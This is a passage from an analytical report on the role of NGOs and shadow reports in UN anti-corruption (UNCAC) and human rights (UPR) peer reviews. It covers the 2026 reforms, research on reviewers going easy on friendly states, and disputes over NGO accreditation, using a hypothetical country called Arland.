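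The resolution doesn't mention publishing the checklist, and it leaves the exclusion from the Review Group in place. The Coalition had wanted the parts on civil society to be mandatory but still welcomed the resolution, partly because UNODC can now cite it when encouraging a hesitant government to involve NGOs. That may help with officials who are unsure what the rules allow, but it gives UNODC no power over a government that has already decided to refuse.

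### The documents for the 2027 reviews

Resolution 11/2 left governments to write a new checklist, a blueprint for country reports and summaries, and a realistic model schedule. The wording of these documents mattered because it could turn a general encouragement into a question every state has to answer.

According to the Coalition, David Pimm of Canada's foreign ministry proposed a checklist question at a June 2026 event on whether each state had consulted nongovernmental groups. A state that hadn't could explain why and say whether it would do so later. If Arland answered "no", its reviewers would see the answer and could ask about it, though Arland still wouldn't have to consult anyone. The Coalition also wanted questions on corruption trends and the results of new laws. Daniel Mol Marcolino, a Brazilian official, thought a simpler checklist would make it easier for governments to involve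 civil society.

The secretariat suggested a schedule of 13 months per review, with more time for the stages that tend to run late. This is more than twice the original six-month target but about a fifth of the average in the first phase. Reviews would be much faster if states kept to this schedule, but the six-month target did not make them hurry.

The Review Group agreed on the three documents on 4 September 2026. NGOs had no formal part in its discussions, so the Coalition held an event in Vienna on 31 August to exchange views with governments (UNCAC Coalition, *Finalizing the UNCAC IRM next phase key review documents*, 2026). UNODC announced that a special session of the Conference adopted the documents by consensus on 6 November, after technical amendments earlier that month. NGOs could attend that session as observers, since the Conference is open to them, but governments had settled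 almost everything by then.

Governments have replaced the checklist, the report format and the timetable. The new report format is meant to include the annex. UNODC did not say in its announcement whether the checklist includes Canada's question or whether governments kept the 13 months. The documents do not make NGO participation compulsory, since the resolution behind them leaves that decision to each state.

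Morocco's ambassador, Azzeddine Farhane, welcomed the documents and called for transparency and a role for civil society, according to allAfrica. He also wanted the review to remain intergovernmental, cooperative and non-punitive. Morocco has signed the Transparency Pledge, so it has promised to support NGO observers. Other governments may also be comfortable with observers in a review that remains intergovernmental, because governments would still make all the decisions.

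UNODC is still writing guidance on how to fill in the new checklist and plans to finish the guidance by April 2027. Governments don't have to adopt it formally, and the secretariat has invited NGOs to send suggestions. Transparency International wants it to include a request for figures on investigations, prosecutions, convictions and acquittals. With these figures, reviewers could judge how a law works even in a country where no NGO had written a report.

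The second phase begins with the drawing of lots in May 2027, and the first reviews should follow soon after. They will again cover criminal law, law enforcement and international cooperation, while the Coalition's existing parallel reports cover prevention and asset recovery. Groups that want to contribute to the first reviews will therefore need to do new research, and those in countries reviewed in the first year will have little time for it.

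Groups in other countries will have longer to approach their reviewers. Under the old rules, the reviewing states were drawn by lot one year at a time. Resolution 11/2 asks the Review Group to draw both the states under review and their reviewers at the start of the cycle. An NGO in a country due for review in 2029 could know in 2027 which two governments to approach, and begin with their embassies. Its own government will have the same two years to win the reviewers over.

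## The case that outside reports correct lenient reviewers

NGOs that write parallel reports complain that the government under review supplies most of the evidence about itself. In August 2025, a group of independent experts with mandates from the UN Human Rights Council supported these NGOs in an address to the parties to UNCAC. The group included the special rapporteurs on freedom of assembly, freedom of expression and human rights defenders. According to the UNCAC Coalition (2025), no such group had addressed the parties before.

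The experts asked governments to publish every document that goes into or comes out of a review, including NGO submissions. They also wanted a public calendar, observer status for NGOs in all the convention's bodies, and a global mechanism to track reprisals against people who fight corruption. They said reviewers should consider findings from the UPR. They argued that Article 13 and human rights law oblige governments to let civil society take part, and that governments should see civil society "not as an obstacle, but as an indispensable partner". Resolution 11/2, which governments adopted that December, met these requests only in part.

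U4's *Future-proofing UNCAC reviews through transparency and civil society* (2025), co-written by a member of the Coalition's staff, makes the practical case most plainly. It argues that without NGOs, reviewers rely on the state's own data, hear too little about sensitive subjects and lack local knowledge, so their findings are less credible. Transparency International New Zealand says parallel reports fill the gaps in official reporting. In a submission to the convention's Conference, Transparency International argued that weak reviews and the exclusion of NGOs from UNCAC's smaller bodies add to a worldwide decline in civic freedom. UPR Info's *The battle against corruption* (2025) supports the experts' idea of using UPR findings in anti-corruption reviews, and UPR Info expects this to make those reviews more inclusive and effective.

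These groups are not independent sources. The Coalition coordinated the experts' statement, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Civil Society Should Have a Role in Reviewing Compliance with UNCAC*, and the experts echoed the Coalition's open letter. UPR Info has written a guide with the Coalition, and Transparency International New Zealand belongs to it. The 4 December version of the letter, *Enhancing Anti-Corruption Efforts Globally* (2025), has 521 signatories from 125 countries. This shows that the campaign has broad support, but its argument needs evidence from people outside the campaign.

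### From a missing fact to a spoken criticism

In the anti-corruption review, reviewers depend mainly on the government's own checklist. On U4's stricter reading of the rules, reviewers may consider only what the state gives them and may not ask an NGO for information. If Arland's government leaves out the 40 senior officials who never declared their assets, its reviewers may have no other way to learn of them.

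Almost all country visits include people from outside government, but the government chooses whom to invite. When U4 surveyed NGOs, 46 per cent of respondents named governments' failure to invite critical groups as one of the biggest weaknesses of the process. Only 37 of the about 700 members of the Coalition's network who received the survey replied, and those with a grievance were probably more likely to answer.

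*The relational politics of shame* (Terman and Voeten, 2017) notes that governments' recommendations in the UPR rarely reveal new abuses, so the point about missing facts is weaker there. Outside reports are therefore most useful as a source of facts in the anti-corruption review, where NGOs have the least access.

A delegate who embarrasses a partner may damage an alliance, a contract or a working relationship. The lawyers' association in Arland has no gas contract to lose, so it can say what Dunmere's delegate won't, though it may lose other things. Gina Romero, the special rapporteur on freedom of assembly, said in the UNCAC Coalition's *Civic space is not an obstacle to anti-corruption* (2025) that those who expose corruption often "pay the highest price".

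Publication then gives a willing delegate, such as Corvia's, a source to cite, and Dunmere's delegate can no longer claim that he didn't know. But that puts pressure on him only if someone compares the lawyers' count with what he said, and if he or his government minds the comparison.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists have studied a similar problem inside government. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways the US Congress can supervise federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself, for example by examining a sample of an agency's decisions. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to complain and steps in when they do. Patrols take a lot of time and may find nothing, while alarms take less of Congress's time because the people an agency has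 harmed do most of the watching.

Governments could run a treaty in the same way. Raustiala (2004), in *Police Patrols & Fire Alarms in the NAAEC*, applied the distinction to an environmental agreement between Canada, Mexico and the United States. The agreement let private groups complain that a government was not enforcing its own environmental laws. He noted that treaties among many states rarely let private parties challenge a government, although some human rights treaties do.

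*Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* argues that who monitors a treaty depends largely on whether the victims of a violation share their government's interests and whether they can detect violations cheaply. An exporter who faces an illegal foreign tariff can usually expect her government to take up the case. People held for a week by Arland's police can't, because their own government is responsible. But they know exactly how long they were held, and a lawyers' association can collect that information for much less than an international inspectorate could. By this reasoning, human rights and corruption are well suited to fire-alarm monitoring.

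UNODC has helped NGOs act as monitors since 2011 by training them on the convention, with money from several governments and help from the Coalition. Government officials attend the same courses. Many groups still don't know that they could contribute. In U4's survey, 62 per cent of respondents named NGOs' ignorance of the review as a barrier in their country, and the same share named ignorance of the convention, while 43 per cent named government distrust or dislike of civil society. Better publicity might therefore produce more parallel reports even under the present rules.

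Reviewing states have less reason than legislators to act on a complaint, so complaints that prompt action in Congress may not do so in Geneva. A member of Congress who answers a complaint may win the votes of the people who made it, but Belmark's delegate represents Belmark, and nobody in Arland can vote for his government. Scholars disagree about how well oversight works even within a single country. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) described some who thought that legislators who delegate power to officials have in effect given it up, and others who assumed that oversight could keep the officials in line.

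### How much easier governments go on their friends

Outsiders would have little to correct if reviewing states were already frank with one another. Terman and Voeten tested this on 41,066 recommendations from the UPR's first 20 sessions. UPR Info had classified each recommendation by the action requested, and they grouped its categories into three levels of severity. In the mildest recommendations, reviewers praise the state or ask for very little, such as sharing its best practices. In the middle group, they make general requests, and in the most demanding, they ask the state to change its behaviour. States accepted 96 per cent of the mildest recommendations, 84 per cent of the middle group and 56 per cent of the most demanding.

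The researchers then examined about 58,000 pairs of governments, each a state under review and a possible reviewer. Their model allowed for some governments being harsh with everyone and some countries attracting harsh comments from everyone. It also accounted for the year, the region, differences in human rights records, and whether the reviewer spoke at all, which happened in a quarter of the pairs.

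Terman and Voeten found that governments were milder with their friends, though usually not by much. The clearest results came from voting in the UN General Assembly. When two governments' voting was closer by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread), the reviewer's recommendations were on average 0.13 less severe on the three-level scale, about the same as one recommendation in eight dropping by a level. Military allies were milder by 0.04, or one recommendation in 25. Countries that bought weapons from the state under review were milder by 0.08 or 0.09, depending on the model. Sellers were not measurably milder with their customers.

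Donors were gentler when they reviewed countries to which they gave a large share of their aid. For a donor that spends a tenth of its aid on one country, the estimates imply a drop of 0.06 to 0.08. The study found no consistent effect when recipients reviewed their donors, although an African diplomat told another researcher that he would "think twice" about criticizing Western donors.

There was no sign of return favours either. Governments facing their own review in the same year spoke more often, but their recommendations were no softer. This is a fairly weak test, since every government knows it will be reviewed within about five years and so might always be polite.

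The severity scale may also miss some leniency. If Dunmere told Arland to build more schools immediately, the recommendation would count as severe, even though Arland might much prefer to discuss schools than police stations. Terman found in related work that geopolitical adversaries are more likely to criticize each other on sensitive issues that undermine a government's legitimacy.

Tunisia's 2008 review is an extreme example of friendly reviewing. Of the 64 states that spoke, more than 50 congratulated the country on its human rights record. Japan, a donor, called it a model of democracy. France, a donor and the former colonial power, avoided the subjects of torture and freedom of expression. But friendly states were sometimes severe in other reviews. Across the whole dataset, states made 1,454 recommendations at the highest level of severity to their military allies and 339 to countries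 they supplied with arms.

States are also more likely to formally accept criticism from a friendly state. For each standard deviation of closeness in UN voting, states were six percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation, after controlling for its subject and severity. Among the most demanding recommendations, the difference was eight points. States were about five points more likely to accept a recommendation if it came from one of their arms suppliers. The results for military allies and aid donors depended on which other factors the model included.

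Terman and Voeten conclude that politics gives the UPR whatever influence it has. A government can dismiss an enemy's criticism as hostility, but a friend has little reason to criticise unless its concern is sincere. They don't claim that favouritism is good, and they measured only whether states accepted recommendations, not whether those states later treated people better.

Cox (2019), in *State Human Rights Performance and Recommendations under the Universal Periodic Review*, asked whether the reviews reflect countries' human rights records. He used a 0-to-14 index of respect for rights such as free speech, free elections and freedom of religion, and compared each country's score with the number of strong recommendations it received on civil and political rights. He covered the first cycle and 126 reviews from the second, and accounted for population, economic size, region and review date.

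Countries received almost four more strong recommendations for each point worse they scored on the index. A country with the worst possible score would therefore receive roughly fifty more than one with the best. Cox counted a recommendation more than once if it covered several subjects, so the number of separate recommendations may be smaller. He found the same pattern for women's rights. This suggests that reviewing governments respond to the facts, even if they adjust their criticism for friends.

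African and Latin American states received fewer strong recommendations on civil and political rights than expected from their records. Cox saw this as support for the complaint that some governments fill the list of speakers with friendly states. His other results make this explanation less certain, because friendly speakers should reduce the share of recommendations that are strong. That share was higher for African states, and overall it had little to do with a country's record.

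These studies found leniency, but it was modest on average. An outside report could improve a typical review somewhat, and one like Tunisia's a great deal. Neither study measured what happens when reviewers have such a report. Terman and Voeten suggest that the anti-corruption review may show similar favouritism, but this would be hard to check in the same way, because researchers can't see which criticisms the reviewers and the state removed from its reports.

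### What other anti-corruption reviews allow

Several anti-corruption reviews already give NGOs much of what the Coalition wants. The table shows three of the reviews U4 compared with UNCAC. The Istanbul plan is a review programme for countries in Eastern Europe and Central Asia rather than a treaty.

| Review | What NGOs may send | How NGOs meet reviewers | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
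| OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, 46 states | Written submissions after a public call | Panels during a compulsory visit; the government chooses the guests, and its officials may attend but should not intervene | The full report, and NGO submissions if the state agrees |
| Inter-American Convention against Corruption, 34 states | An alternative report that answers the same questionnaire as the government | Panels without officials, and a meeting with the expert committee before its plenary session | The full report, including NGO comments that the committee considers relevant |
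| Istanbul Anti-Corruption Action Plan, 9 states | Answers to a separate survey | Panels that the secretariat organizes without officials; NGOs may also propose changes to the draft report | The full report, with a section on outside views in each of nine chapters |

The Inter-American rules would help the anti-corruption group in Arland most with its figures. If the government answered the question on asset declarations by quoting the law, the group could answer the same question with its count of 40 missing declarations, and the reviewers could ask about the difference. Under the Istanbul rules, the group could also tell the reviewers in private why the ethics office had punished nobody.

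All three still leave the government some influence. An OECD member can still choose whom the reviewers meet. The sections on outside views in the Istanbul reports tend to be short and don't name the organizations behind each point. Advocates also sometimes overstate the contrast with UNCAC. U4's 2025 article describes the Inter-American and Istanbul reviews as requiring NGO submissions, but its longer 2024 study describes them as inviting submissions. The summary of that study mentions "at least seven other anti-corruption treaties" that support participation, but three of the seven reviews it lists as accepting written submissions deal with human rights or labour.

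These reviews are also much smaller than UNCAC's. Nine governments that volunteer for close scrutiny may accept things that a worldwide conference would reject, particularly if it decides by consensus. But the OECD and Inter-American reviews have dozens of members each, so outside submissions can work with more than a handful of countries.

It is less clear that openness makes reviewers stricter. U4 compared rules and interviewed people who knew the reviews, but did not measure how severe the reviews' findings were. It quotes a 2023 study of six peer reviews, prepared for UNCAC's Implementation Review Group, which reported that outside contributions "are considered to improve the quality" of country reports. This finding is encouraging because it comes from the official side, but it reports opinion.

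### Who makes a silent reviewer pay

Dunmere's delegate will change his statement only if staying silent would be worse for him than speaking. Publishing a shadow report doesn't ensure this. In the anti-corruption review, outsiders often can't tell whether a summary is mild because the reviewer was timid or because the government argued a brave reviewer into softening it.

Every speech in the UPR is public, yet more than 50 states still congratulated Tunisia. NGOs have tried to embarrass lenient reviewers. In 2009, the advocacy group UN Watch published *A Mutual Praise Society*, a scorecard of countries. But a scorecard affects a government only if someone the government depends on reads it.

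A harder test came in 2015, when leaked documents indicated that Britain and Saudi Arabia had traded votes to win seats on the Human Rights Council. A planned Saudi execution was causing outrage at the time. When a television interviewer pressed David Cameron, then the British prime minister, about the deal, he replied, "We have a relationship with Saudi Arabia." The case concerned an election rather than a review, but Cameron defended the relationship openly despite evidence, publicity and a free press, which are most of what the argument relies on.

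The institutions that run peer reviews could penalize lenient reviewers themselves, but U4 describes no such penalty in any of the mechanisms it compares. The OECD's anti-bribery group has the strongest tools in the comparison, all of them aimed at the state under review. It can criticize a country publicly for failing to act on recommendations, write to its ministers, send a high-level mission and finally suspend it from the next phase of monitoring. People U4 interviewed said governments feel this pressure.

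That leaves voters, journalists and opposition parties in the reviewing country. Terman and Voeten mention public outrage as one reason a government might criticize a friend, but did not study when this happens. This seems most likely where the press is free and people already care about the country under review, perhaps because many have family there. A foreign lawyers' association can put little pressure on a reviewing government that jails its own journalists.

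Shadow reports may also reach reviewers whose criticism is unlikely to work. According to UChicago News, Terman argues in her later book that governments shame one another most often where shaming is least likely to work, and that it can make abuses worse. A rival of Arland would gladly read out the lawyers' figures, and Arland could then dismiss them as hostile propaganda. A friendly government has more influence because it has something to withhold. Terman's examples, quoted in Inside Story, include security cooperation and trade.

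The lawyers would therefore do better to spend their time on Arland's friends than on its enemies, even though the friends are harder to persuade. They could start with any friend whose delegate, like Corvia's, already wants to speak.

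## The case for keeping the review between governments

In November 2026, Morocco's ambassador in Vienna made a mild case for keeping the anti-corruption review between governments. According to allAfrica, he wanted the review to belong to the states that take part, so that they could progress through trust, mutual respect and shared learning. In his view, a good review helps a government see its weaknesses and the obstacles to reform. He saw a role for civil society within the limits of national law, which would let each government decide how NGOs take part.

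Russia and 15 other states, including China, Iran and Pakistan, took a stricter position in December 2025. They said the review must remain intergovernmental and non-intrusive and must not rank countries, according to the UNCAC Coalition's *UNCAC CoSP11 Plenary Discussion* (2026). Yet China had included people from outside government in its own country visit in June 2025, and Namibia, which joined the statement, has let reviewers meet NGOs with no officials in the room. Some of these governments seem willing to involve NGOs but object to being required to.

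A government can oppose that duty and still accept that NGOs publish what they like. So an argument against giving shadow reports an official place in the review may not be an argument against publishing them.

### The bargain of 2009

Governments argued about the design of the review for three years. Joutsen and Graycar (2012) describe the talks in *When Experts and Diplomats Agree*. Joutsen was Finland's chief negotiator and later interviewed key negotiators from both sides. Finland belongs to the European Union, which wanted an open review, but he and Graycar take the other side's worries seriously.

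At a conference in Bali in early 2008, the EU, the United States and Canada wanted experts to collect information from many sources, visit the country under review and publish a report with recommendations. The Group of 77 and China, a coalition of developing countries for which Pakistan spoke, wanted reports based only on information from states. In a paper that September, the coalition added that nobody should disclose a state's information without that state's consent or use it for political or economic purposes.

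Supporters of this controlled review feared that foreign experts would misread an unfamiliar legal system and that hostile NGOs would use the review for their own ends. They also worried that investors might treat a report as the UN's verdict on how corrupt a country was, that donors might attach new conditions to their aid, and that visits would take money from help with reforms. Opponents tended to see these objections as a wish to avoid scrutiny. Some of them probably were, but a poor country can lose investment over a report, and its reviewers don't share that loss.

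The coalition was less united than it looked. Most Latin American countries already used peer review under the Inter-American convention, and several developing countries came to support parts of the open model. In Doha in November 2009, about a dozen negotiators, mostly diplomats, worked out a compromise under which other states would conduct the review, but the state under review would control visits and the final report.

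Negotiators on both sides thought they had won. One who favoured controlled review estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of that side's proposals had gone through without significant change. Those who favoured open review expected visits, NGO involvement and publication to spread as governments gained confidence. But Global Integrity, an anti-corruption NGO, thought the new mechanism had "virtually zero potential for changing lives on the ground".

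Governments have since allowed more visits and published more reports than the voluntary rules required, which counts in favour of the gradual approach. But that approach has done little about governments that invite only friendly groups.

### What officials say in private

Suppose an official in Arland's ethics office knows that the office lost many asset declarations when it changed its computer system. She might admit this over lunch to an expert from Belmark, especially if his office had once made the same mistake, but she would be much less likely to admit it in front of a journalist or a critical NGO. The local group can show that 40 declarations are missing, but it may take someone inside the office to explain why. If the review makes her too afraid to do more than recite the law, the reviewers lose information that a shadow report may not provide.

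Supporters of the present rules also say that a government is more likely to act on a report it has helped to write. *The authority of peer reviews among states in the global governance of corruption* (Jongen, 2018) reports this argument from several delegates, mostly from Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. Jongen compared the IRM with two more demanding reviews, those of the OECD's anti-bribery group and the Council of Europe's GRECO. In the second half of 2015 she surveyed 558 officials who took part in these reviews, of whom 272 responded. She also interviewed 45 officials. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 4, where higher is better.

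| Quality of the review | OECD anti-bribery group | GRECO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts peer pressure on states | 2.92 | 2.69 | 2.30 |
| Creates public pressure | 2.61 | 2.61 | 2.10 |
| Gives an accurate picture of states' performance | 2.96 | 3.07 | 2.68 |
| Helps states learn from each other | 2.94 | 2.97 | 2.91 |
| Is free of political bias | 2.44 | 2.97 | 2.60 |

Officials thought the two stricter reviews created more pressure and gave a more accurate picture, while the ratings for learning were almost the same. A review can therefore create pressure and still support learning.

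The stricter reviews also offer the best evidence for confidentiality. Delegates to both GRECO and the OECD group discuss country reports in closed meetings, partly so that they can speak freely. GRECO publishes a full report only if the state agrees. When Jongen studied the OECD group, it gave NGOs no formal part in its evaluations, though reviewers consulted them during visits. A review can evidently earn officials' respect with closed meetings and a small role for outsiders.

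But these reviews have other safeguards that the IRM lacks. Country visits are compulsory, reviewers use several sources, and the state under review has no vote on its own report. Other governments question the state about the draft in private, so the confidentiality protects a real debate. In the IRM, the Review Group does not discuss individual reports. One delegate told Jongen that its meetings were "just countries reading out statements". Any frank conversation has to happen earlier, between the state and its two reviewers.

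Openness can still have drawbacks. Carraro and Jongen (2018), in *Leaving the Doors Open or Keeping them Closed?*, compared the IRM with the much more public UPR, using a survey and 43 interviews with people involved in the two reviews. They found that transparency increased the pressure participants perceived but harmed mutual learning. It also seemed unable to ensure that states were treated equally.

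The two studies may be compatible if an audience during the discussion harms learning more than a report published afterwards. UPR delegates speak in public, whereas OECD delegates argue in private and publish the result. This is only a guess, because the reviews differ in many other ways. *The Authority of Peer Reviews Among States*, by Conzelmann, Carraro and colleagues, extended the comparison to trade and economic reviews. It traces differences in authority to the design of a review, its policy field, and the size and variety of its membership. All this research depends heavily on what participants believe, so it can't show which reviews reduce corruption.

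The official in Arland therefore has a good claim to a private conversation. That claim doesn't justify keeping the local group's count out of the reviewers' file, since the group didn't learn it from the review. It justifies stopping the group from publishing only if the group's report reproduces a leaked draft or something an official told the reviewers in confidence.

### A treaty that almost everyone has joined

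Nearly every country belongs to the UN anti-corruption convention, including many that don't take part in any stricter review. U4's *How to make the UN Convention against Corruption's Implementation Review Mechanism more effective* presents this breadth as a source of the review's legitimacy. A mild review that includes a reluctant country may do more good than a strict one that the country refuses to join.

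Some African and Asia-Pacific delegates told Jongen that fewer states would join if the optional parts of the IRM became compulsory. One delegate described a fear that states would gradually lose sovereignty if they gave up control over one matter, such as publication. These delegates may also have more to lose, since African officials rated the IRM's contribution to mutual learning at 3.20 out of 4, compared with 2.50 for Western Europeans, and most African states took part in no other anti-corruption peer review.

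The threat to membership is less convincing given when states joined. The convention already had 141 parties in November 2009, according to Transparency International's *UN anti-corruption meeting develops worrisome trend* (2009). Nearly three quarters of today's 192 parties therefore joined before governments had settled how the review would work. They may have expected to keep it mild, and they did. But a state that disliked new rules would now have to leave the treaty or stop cooperating, and would risk losing help with extradition and recovering stolen assets.

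The UPR is another comparison because it circulates outside evidence and still covers every UN member. Israel and the United States missed their reviews because of wider quarrels with the Human Rights Council, so their absences are weak evidence of the effect of NGO submissions.

Consensus is a more serious obstacle than withdrawal, because it lets a few governments hold up a change that most would accept. Supporters of openness can do the same. In December 2025, the United States said it would not support the next phase without mandatory publication of reports, but the resolution governments adopted left publication voluntary. U4 accepts that forceful measures like the OECD's fall outside the spirit of the convention, but it still recommends making both visits and consultation of NGOs compulsory.

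These arguments concern the official rules. Arland can threaten to leave a treaty that gives NGOs too large a role, but leaving would not stop a local group from publishing its count.

### Whom NGOs answer to

Voters can remove a government but not the head of an NGO. An NGO may also depend on money from abroad. Such funding would make the fear of hostile NGOs more plausible, although Joutsen and Graycar don't mention foreign funders among the worries of 2009. If Belmark's aid agency paid for the shadow report on Arland and Belmark then reviewed Arland, Belmark's government could influence both the official review and the supposedly independent evidence. Most parallel reports cover countries that receive aid, so those governments have some reason to ask whose priorities the reports serve.

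This is a reason for NGOs to disclose their funders and explain how they collected their evidence. At the convention's conferences, some governments have instead tried to keep particular NGOs out. The first known objection was to a Philippine network before the 2006 conference, and the government that raised it later withdrew it. In 2009, governments objected to a Georgian group and an Algerian one. Algeria's objection reportedly reached the UN two weeks after the deadline. A member of the Coalition warned in Transparency International BiH's *Georgian NGO blocked from UN anticorruption conference* (2009) that letting the Georgian objection stand would set "a dangerous precedent".

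The dispute also reached the Review Group, where a few governments objected to NGO observers in 2010. A year later, governments settled on separate briefings, which Transparency International's *Civil Society Locked out at UN Anti-Corruption Summit* (2011) called a poor compromise. Objections continued at the conferences, with little explanation. The UNCAC Coalition (2017) complained that it could not find out which other groups had failed to get observer status that year, or why.

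In 2021, Turkey objected to the participation of eight groups, including Access Info Europe and Transparency International Georgia. It gave no evidence, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (2021), an NGO. Several delegations disagreed but did not force a vote. The conference put off the decision for two years, so one government could keep eight groups out by objecting.

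Governments that wanted the NGOs present then began to put objections to a vote. In October 2022, parties to the UN convention on organized crime overturned objections to three NGOs by 57 votes to 7, according to the UNCAC Coalition (2022). At the anti-corruption conference in Atlanta in December 2023, Azerbaijan and Turkey objected to five groups. Turkey withdrew its objections as the meeting began. The conference then held its first vote on the matter and admitted all registered observers, which ARTICLE 19's *Atlanta Civil Society Declaration* (2023) welcomed as historic.

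Most of these accounts come from the NGOs' side. Because the objecting governments rarely gave public reasons, it is hard to judge whether any of their concerns were sound. Transparency International (2021) supported a proposal by the conference's president for guidelines on a fair and transparent procedure. Such a procedure would also help a government with a genuine concern by letting it present its evidence and ask the NGO to reply.

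An election is a poor test of who may supply evidence. Arland's voters did not elect Belmark's government either, yet it reviews their country. If the ethics office confirms that 40 declarations are missing, the figure is correct no matter who paid for the count. Reviewers could reasonably require an NGO to name its funders before they put its report in the official file. Concern about funding also supports requiring a disclosure on the cover of a published report, but not a ban. To justify a ban, a government would need a broader argument about foreign influence, which might also apply to newspapers and universities that receive money from abroad.

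### Law, practice and accusations

Reviewers can compare Arland's statute with the treaty and often reach a result that both sides accept. They are much less able to establish whether a minister took a bribe, because they can't compel witnesses to testify and the minister has no trial in which to answer the accusation. If their report repeated it, readers might believe the UN had confirmed it. The 2008 Bali resolution therefore called for a technical, non-adversarial review.

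Jongen's interviews with officials give some support for this approach. Many officials described the IRM's country reviews as very technical and free of political bias. In the OECD group, officials reported that friendly states defended each other and that delegates were sometimes lenient toward neighbours or countries with similar legal systems. Several delegates admitted doing this themselves. A reviewer who compares statutes may have fewer chances to favour a friendly state.

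But GRECO also examines how institutions work in practice, and officials rated it the least biased of the three. One delegate said the IRM's legal analyses reveal little about how well a country fights corruption. If reviewers looked only at Arland's law on asset declarations, they would praise it even though a third of senior officials ignore it. Governments have partly accepted this objection, since the next phase of the IRM also covers how measures work in practice.

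The ethics office can check the local group's count against its own records. But a claim that a particular minister filed nothing because he is hiding a stolen fortune accuses him of a crime. Publishing it could ruin an innocent person or, if it is true, warn the minister before prosecutors secure the evidence. These risks are a good argument against publishing the accusation, at least until the group has strong proof and has considered the effect on any investigation. Reviewers could accept the figures for the official file and leave accusations against individuals to prosecutors and courts.

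### The unfinished rules of the Cybercrime Convention

Governments are having a similar argument about the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which they signed in Hanoi in 2025. The treaty covers cooperation on cybercrime investigations and electronic evidence, and its parties will hold a conference like the anti-corruption convention's. In January 2026, a committee of governments failed to agree on the conference's rules, particularly Rules 16 and 17 on participation by NGOs and other outsiders. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that a proposal by Mexico became the basis for further talks.

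The disputed points are how long an NGO should stay accredited, when it may speak and whether it may discuss a particular country's situation. Short accreditation would let governments reconsider more often which NGOs they admit. A ban on naming countries would keep contested allegations out of the meeting, but it would also exclude well-supported facts. The argument about membership is probably stronger for a new treaty, which still has to attract parties, than for the anti-corruption convention.

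NGOs also have a direct interest in how states use this treaty. Anjum and Abdalla warn that cross-border access to electronic evidence can expose journalists and human rights defenders to surveillance where safeguards are weak. Suppose an NGO found that Arland's police had used the treaty to obtain a reporter's private messages from abroad. Under a ban on country references, the NGO could publish the case and give copies to delegates, but it could not mention Arland when it spoke at the conference.

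The rules were still unsettled in late November 2026. Governments had continued the talks informally after January, and outsiders could see little of them.

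## Do the reports change what reviewers say and what governments do?

For a UPR shadow report to change anything in the country it describes, its point usually has to appear in the stakeholder summary and then in another state's recommendation, which the government under review must accept and act on. Researchers have examined each of these steps, mostly in reviews from before 2017, but nobody appears to have followed a large set of reports through all of them.

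Their findings show that states often recommend something close to what NGOs asked for. It is much harder to tell how often states do so because NGOs asked, or how often reform follows.

### Getting into the summary

From 2008 to 2016, the UN office gave more space in its summaries to reputable organizations, reports in neutral language and reports backed by more organizations. This finding comes from comparing the summaries with reports from more than 7,000 organizations and coalitions. The summaries name their sources, which made it possible to work out how much of the text came from each report.

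Consultative status with the UN served as one sign of a good reputation. Groups with either of the two higher grades of status got more space than groups with none, but groups on the roster, the lowest grade, did not.

Well-known organizations may also write better reports, so the office may not be judging groups by their names. The amount of space a group gets also doesn't show whether the office kept its most important point. For example, a summary could give the lawyers' association in Arland three lines on police training but leave out the 300 people who waited more than a week to see a judge.

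It is less clear whether a report loses space when many others are submitted about the same country. One statistical model showed this effect and another did not, which is surprising given the ten-page limit. If the other patterns still hold, Arland's lawyers could improve their chances without new evidence by writing calmly and finding an accredited partner to co-sign.

*The Universal Periodic Review* (McMahon, 2013) compared a few summaries with the original submissions and found that the office had left out only a modest number of recommendations. Those summaries came from the first cycle, when outside groups submitted about 3,200 documents, or roughly 17 per country (Beckstrand, 2015, *Recommendations, Rhetoric, and Reporting*). The latest review of the United States drew 192 submissions, which gave the office far more to cut. But the office may still keep a recommendation when it cuts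 the supporting evidence, because a recommendation fits in one line.

### What reviewing states repeat

McMahon checked whether the NGO recommendations in the summaries from December 2008 to May 2012 had matching recommendations from states to the same government. He counted a statement as a recommendation if it used a verb such as "urge", "recommend" or "should". This gave him 6,967 recommendations, and he analysed a sample of 2,448.

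He counted a match as general if a state raised the same issue in terms broad enough to cover the NGO's request. For example, Amnesty International wanted Bahrain to allow demonstrations for election purposes, and Japan recommended that it guarantee freedom of expression, association and peaceful assembly. A specific match had to contain most of the NGO's exact points. Human Rights Watch asked Kazakhstan to cap defamation awards, and the Netherlands recommended that it revise its libel law to limit them.

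States made recommendations matching 1,631 of the 2,448 NGO recommendations that had reached the summary, or 67 per cent. Of these matches, 59 per cent were only general, so about 27 per cent of the NGO recommendations had a close match.

A general match may do little to help Arland's lawyers, who want everyone to see a judge within 48 hours. If Belmark recommended only that Arland "strengthen access to justice", a researcher could count that as a general match, but Arland could hold a seminar for judges and report that it had complied. McMahon suspects that states often take a specific NGO request and make it vaguer, out of diplomatic habit or in the hope of mild treatment in return.

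General matches can also easily occur by chance. States made an average of 111 recommendations per review in the first cycle, according to Lane, and some of these would concern free speech or women's rights in almost any country. McMahon doesn't estimate how many matches would occur by chance. Comparing the NGO recommendations on Bahrain with what states told Kazakhstan would give a rough estimate. If half of them matched there too, 67 per cent would be much weaker evidence of NGO influence.

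By the third cycle, the average had risen to 210 recommendations per review, so the match rate has probably risen too, whether or not NGOs have gained influence.

The 67 per cent figure also has smaller problems. McMahon's sample contains somewhat too many recommendations on disability and freedom of expression, which states matched more often than average, at 78 and 82 per cent. Judging a match is also subjective, and he thinks another team would be unlikely to get exactly the same numbers. Still, an earlier study by Lawrence Moss reached a similar result. According to McMahon, Moss examined the 16 countries reviewed in the UPR's second session, in 2008, and found 745 NGO concerns in the summaries, including plain statements of fact. States made recommendations that corresponded to 70 per cent of these concerns.

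States did have priorities of their own, and they seem comfortable asking one another to ratify treaties. Treaties and other international instruments were the subject of 20 per cent of states' recommendations, but only 9 per cent of those from NGOs.

### Why a match doesn't prove influence

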